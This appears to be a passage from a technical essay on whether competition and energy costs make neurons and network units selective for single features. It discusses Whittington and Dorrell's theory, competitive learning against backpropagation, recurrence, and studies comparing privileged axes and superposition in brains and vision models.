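They also tested nonlinear networks, which the proof doesn't cover. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and reported which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied there. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, hidden units represented region or position but not both. Removing corner combinations from the data, such as the highest region with the highest position, made units represent both, but removing the whole diagonal, a more drastic change, did not.

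The theory could also explain two experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In one experiment the grids warped towards rewarded locations, so the cells mixed reward with position. In the other, rewards rotated the grids but the cells still represented only space. The first experiment used a fixed set of reward locations each day. In the second, the animals also foraged for randomly scattered rewards, so any combination of position and reward could occur. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of rooms with fixed and random rewards, and the units mixed space and reward only when every room had fixed rewards. The explanation fits well, but they devised it after both results were known.

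### Where the energy argument runs out

The published proof of the second theorem contained an error. Whittington and colleagues explain in a corrigendum that the result holds only if each neuron's rate is a linear function of the factors. Real neurons and ReLU units can instead split a signal in two, with one neuron firing when it is positive and another when it is negative, so neither needs a baseline. In their counterexample, four neurons split the two mixtures $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ in this way. Every neuron depends on both factors, and the average energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with readout weights of the same size.

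Splitting $e_1$ and $e_2$ themselves also uses 2/3, because a rotation doesn't change the sum of squares. So once neurons can split signals, mixed and separate neurons use the same energy by this measure. They differ if energy is proportional to the firing rate rather than its square, and this may be closer to the energy impulses use. For uniformly distributed factors, the mixed code then uses slightly less energy, 0.94 compared with 1 for the separate code. If each factor is instead absent 90% of the time and otherwise equal to 1 or −1, the separate code uses 0.20 and the mixed one 0.27. Rarity favors one factor per neuron here, as it does in sparse coding.

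The linear theory may fit the non-sparse neurons in macaque V1 and V4 better than the sparse ones. The non-sparse neurons, with their high baselines, resemble the theory's neurons, while the sparse ones look more like one half of a split pair.

Nonnegativity can also change how closely an artificial network resembles the brain, even without competition between units. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* compares networks with neurons in MSTd, a macaque area that responds to the pattern of motion an animal sees as it moves. Units in its convolutional network often had several preferred directions, but with a nonnegativity constraint their tuning had a single peak, like that of MSTd neurons.

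If this alternative explanation for selective neurons is right, some of the brain's selectivity could come from conditions that most language models don't meet. Their training usually penalizes large weights but not activity, and a LayerNorm after the activation function reintroduces negative values and fixes the overall size of the activity, so lower activity has no advantage.

An energy penalty might do little to separate rare features into different units. Suppose two features each appear on 1% of tokens, independently. One unit that outputs 1 for either feature and 2 when both appear has an average squared activity of 0.0202, while two separate units total 0.02. Sharing a unit therefore uses about 1% more energy, and this difference shrinks as the features become rarer, which is also when superposition causes the least interference.

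Competition and energy costs can also coexist with mixing. In Koren and colleagues' efficient spiking network, similar neurons compete, yet every neuron responds to all three stimulus features, even though the 400 excitatory neurons were more than enough to give each feature its own group. But Koren and colleagues assigned the neurons' preferences at random, so the model assumes mixing and doesn't show that a network would develop it.

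### What a winning unit learns

In competitive learning, competition determines both which unit responds and what it learns. Rumelhart and Zipser described the method in *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning* (1985). The units in a group compete for each input $x$, and only the winner's weights $w$ change:

$$\Delta w = g\,(x - w)$$

With $g = 0.1$, an input of (1, 0) moves the winner's weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45). Over many inputs, the weights settle near the average of the inputs that the unit wins. A unit that wins mostly pictures of cats comes to match the average cat picture, which makes it more likely to win the next picture of a cat.

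With too few units, this rule can also produce units that respond to several things, but it tends to group inputs that resemble each other. Rumelhart and Zipser trained groups of units on the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB. A group of two units sorted the pairs by the letter in one position, so that, for example, one unit responded to both pairs beginning with A. In a group of four, each unit could respond to a different pair.

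Krotov and Hopfield (2019) used a related rule in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, which moves the winner's weights towards the input and those of a strongly driven runner-up away from it. This discourages units from duplicating each other. They used labels only to train the final classification layer. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary one on handwritten digits, but less accurate on small color photographs. Many of its units had weights that looked like digits or parts of them, while the ordinary network's weights looked more like speckle.

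Backpropagation, the method that trains language models, changes a unit's weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\delta\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\delta$ is how much the network's loss would rise if the unit's drive rose slightly. The change is still along the input, but $\delta$ can be positive, negative or zero. A unit that wins an input may therefore move away from it. In the pair code with four units and six features, the layer makes no errors as long as features appear one at a time. Then $\delta$ is zero, and nothing pushes the units to specialize, even though each responds to three unrelated features.

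A competitive activation function does influence which units learn. For SoLU without a LayerNorm and drives of 4, 2, 1 and 1, a small increase in a unit's drive raises its own output by 1.43 times that increase for the strongest unit, 0.30 times for the next, and 0.08 times for each of the two weakest. Since $\delta$ depends on these sensitivities, most of the learning goes to the units that win, as in competitive learning. But the loss still determines the direction of the change, and a unit may reduce the loss by responding to a second, unrelated feature.

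The learning rule is therefore a serious reason to doubt premise 4, but backpropagation does not prevent selectivity. Whittington and colleagues trained their networks with an ordinary loss plus penalties, and the units separated the factors because doing so lowered the total loss. Neuroscientists also don't know whether cortex follows anything like Rumelhart and Zipser's rule. If it doesn't, the contrast with backpropagation is less sharp, and the link between competition and what a neuron learns is less certain in the brain too.

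### Settling over time

An activation function acts once per token, so it can't amplify a small difference in activity between neurons over many rounds, as a recurrent circuit can, or determine which of several overlapping features is really present, as iterative sparse coding does.

An activation function that makes neurons compete has no memory, whereas under strong mutual inhibition a unit with weaker input can keep winning because it was active first. In a transformer, the winner on one token can influence the competition on the next only through attention.

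Depth partly makes up for the lack of recurrence in a feedforward network. A later layer can subtract from a token's vector what an earlier layer added, which resembles explaining away. But the earlier unit has already responded, so its activations still show it as fully active. In a recurrent circuit, the same correction would have silenced the unit, and it would look more selective in recordings.

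How much this weakens premise 4 depends on the kind of selectivity. V1 neurons still preferred particular angles when Ferster and colleagues cooled the cortex, so a single feedforward pass could produce that preference. The extra selectivity from the surround probably depends on feedback or lateral connections, and it has no counterpart in a single activation function.

Recurrence doesn't make neurons selective by itself. Dorrell and colleagues studied recurrent networks that had to produce two oscillations. The recurrence was the same kind throughout, but whether the units separated the oscillations depended on the frequencies. If one frequency is twice the other, as with $\cos t$ and $\cos 2t$, the oscillations never reach −1 together, and their sum never falls below −1.125. One neuron can carry both with a baseline of 1.125, whose square is 1.27, while separate neurons need two baselines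 of 1, whose squares add up to 2. The networks mixed these frequencies. If the ratio is irrational, the two oscillations eventually come arbitrarily close to −1 at the same time, so a mixed neuron needs a baseline of 2, whose square is 4, and the networks kept the oscillations apart.

### Comparing the axes of brains and networks

Many standard comparisons of cortex and artificial networks cannot show whether individual neurons and individual units represent the same things. They measure how far apart two stimuli are in the activity of a whole population, and a rotation leaves all such distances unchanged. For example, suppose two stimuli produce activities of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one population and (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in another. The distance between the stimuli is the same in both populations, although each neuron in the first responds to only one stimulus and the first neuron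 in the second responds to both.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed methods that are sensitive to such rotations and applied them to recordings from several brain systems and to deep convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. If the preferences of single neurons were arbitrary, one person's axes should look like a random rotation of another's. Khosla and colleagues also report that these axes keep fewer neurons active, need less wiring to later stages, and generalize better under biologically realistic constraints.

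This supports the general idea that units in a trained network can come to resemble neurons. It is weak evidence that competition causes the resemblance, because convolutional networks usually apply functions such as ReLU to each unit separately.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether privileged axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, adding a term to the loss that made one layer either match or avoid the axes of the same layer in a reference network. Whichever layer was constrained, the matching networks were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They take this as evidence that nonlinear activation functions make some axes better than others. But their measure of alignment reflects the population as a whole as well as single units, so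 the networks trained to avoid the reference axes may have lost useful information, not just useful axes.

Consistent axes are not necessarily interpretable. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in a network's activity that are easier to interpret than its single units. They took the five images that most activated a unit or direction and scored how alike the images looked, using a measure from another network. To check such a measure, they compared the choices it produced with those of people who had tried to predict which images would activate a unit. Agreement was moderate in the early layers, with a score of up to 0.71 where chance is 0.5, so they concentrated on one early layer with 256 units.

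Klindt and colleagues found the directions by K-means clustering, which groups the layer's activity vectors and uses each group's center as a direction. These directions scored higher than single units and than directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder. They also split the units into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, and clustered each separately. The two halves gave about equally interpretable directions, so units that made little sense individually still carried clear features together.

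The comparison somewhat favors clustering, because images near the center of a cluster produce similar activity by construction, and images that produce similar activity in an early layer tend to look alike. The score also uses only the five strongest images, and in the SoLU study strong examples were a poor guide to a unit's general behavior.

Klindt and colleagues applied the same method to three datasets of visual responses recorded in the brain and report that their conclusions largely held. They suggest that the brain may use superposition too. If so, competition between neurons has not given each feature its own neuron even in the cortex, which the argument takes as its model.

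More recent studies also find interpretable directions, without showing that they correspond to single cells or units. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) used regression to predict the responses of recording channels in human brains from the features of a deep network. In the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, 41% of the visually responsive channels on the left and 44% on the right responded along a particular axis in the network's feature space. The axes were often easy to name, such as one from natural to artificial objects. But each axis was a weighted combination of the network's features, so a channel matched a direction in the network and not necessarily one of its units.

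*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) derived a set of dimensions for each of 162 vision models and measured how many of those dimensions recurred in other models. Models with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that represents objects, with a correlation of 0.74. The study suggests that brains and networks converge because they process the same visual world. That would explain why they share features even if they do not share competition between neurons.

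Evidence for superposition in the brain is hard to interpret because recordings capture only a small fraction of the neurons in an area. A direction that combines several recorded neurons might match the preference of a single unrecorded neuron. Combining neurons also averages out some of their noise, which would make the images that evoke the strongest responses look more alike even if each neuron already represented one feature. Dorrell and colleagues describe a related problem with mixed selectivity. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented only one object. When they analyzed the units as if they knew of only two objects, the units that represented the third appeared to respond to both of the others.
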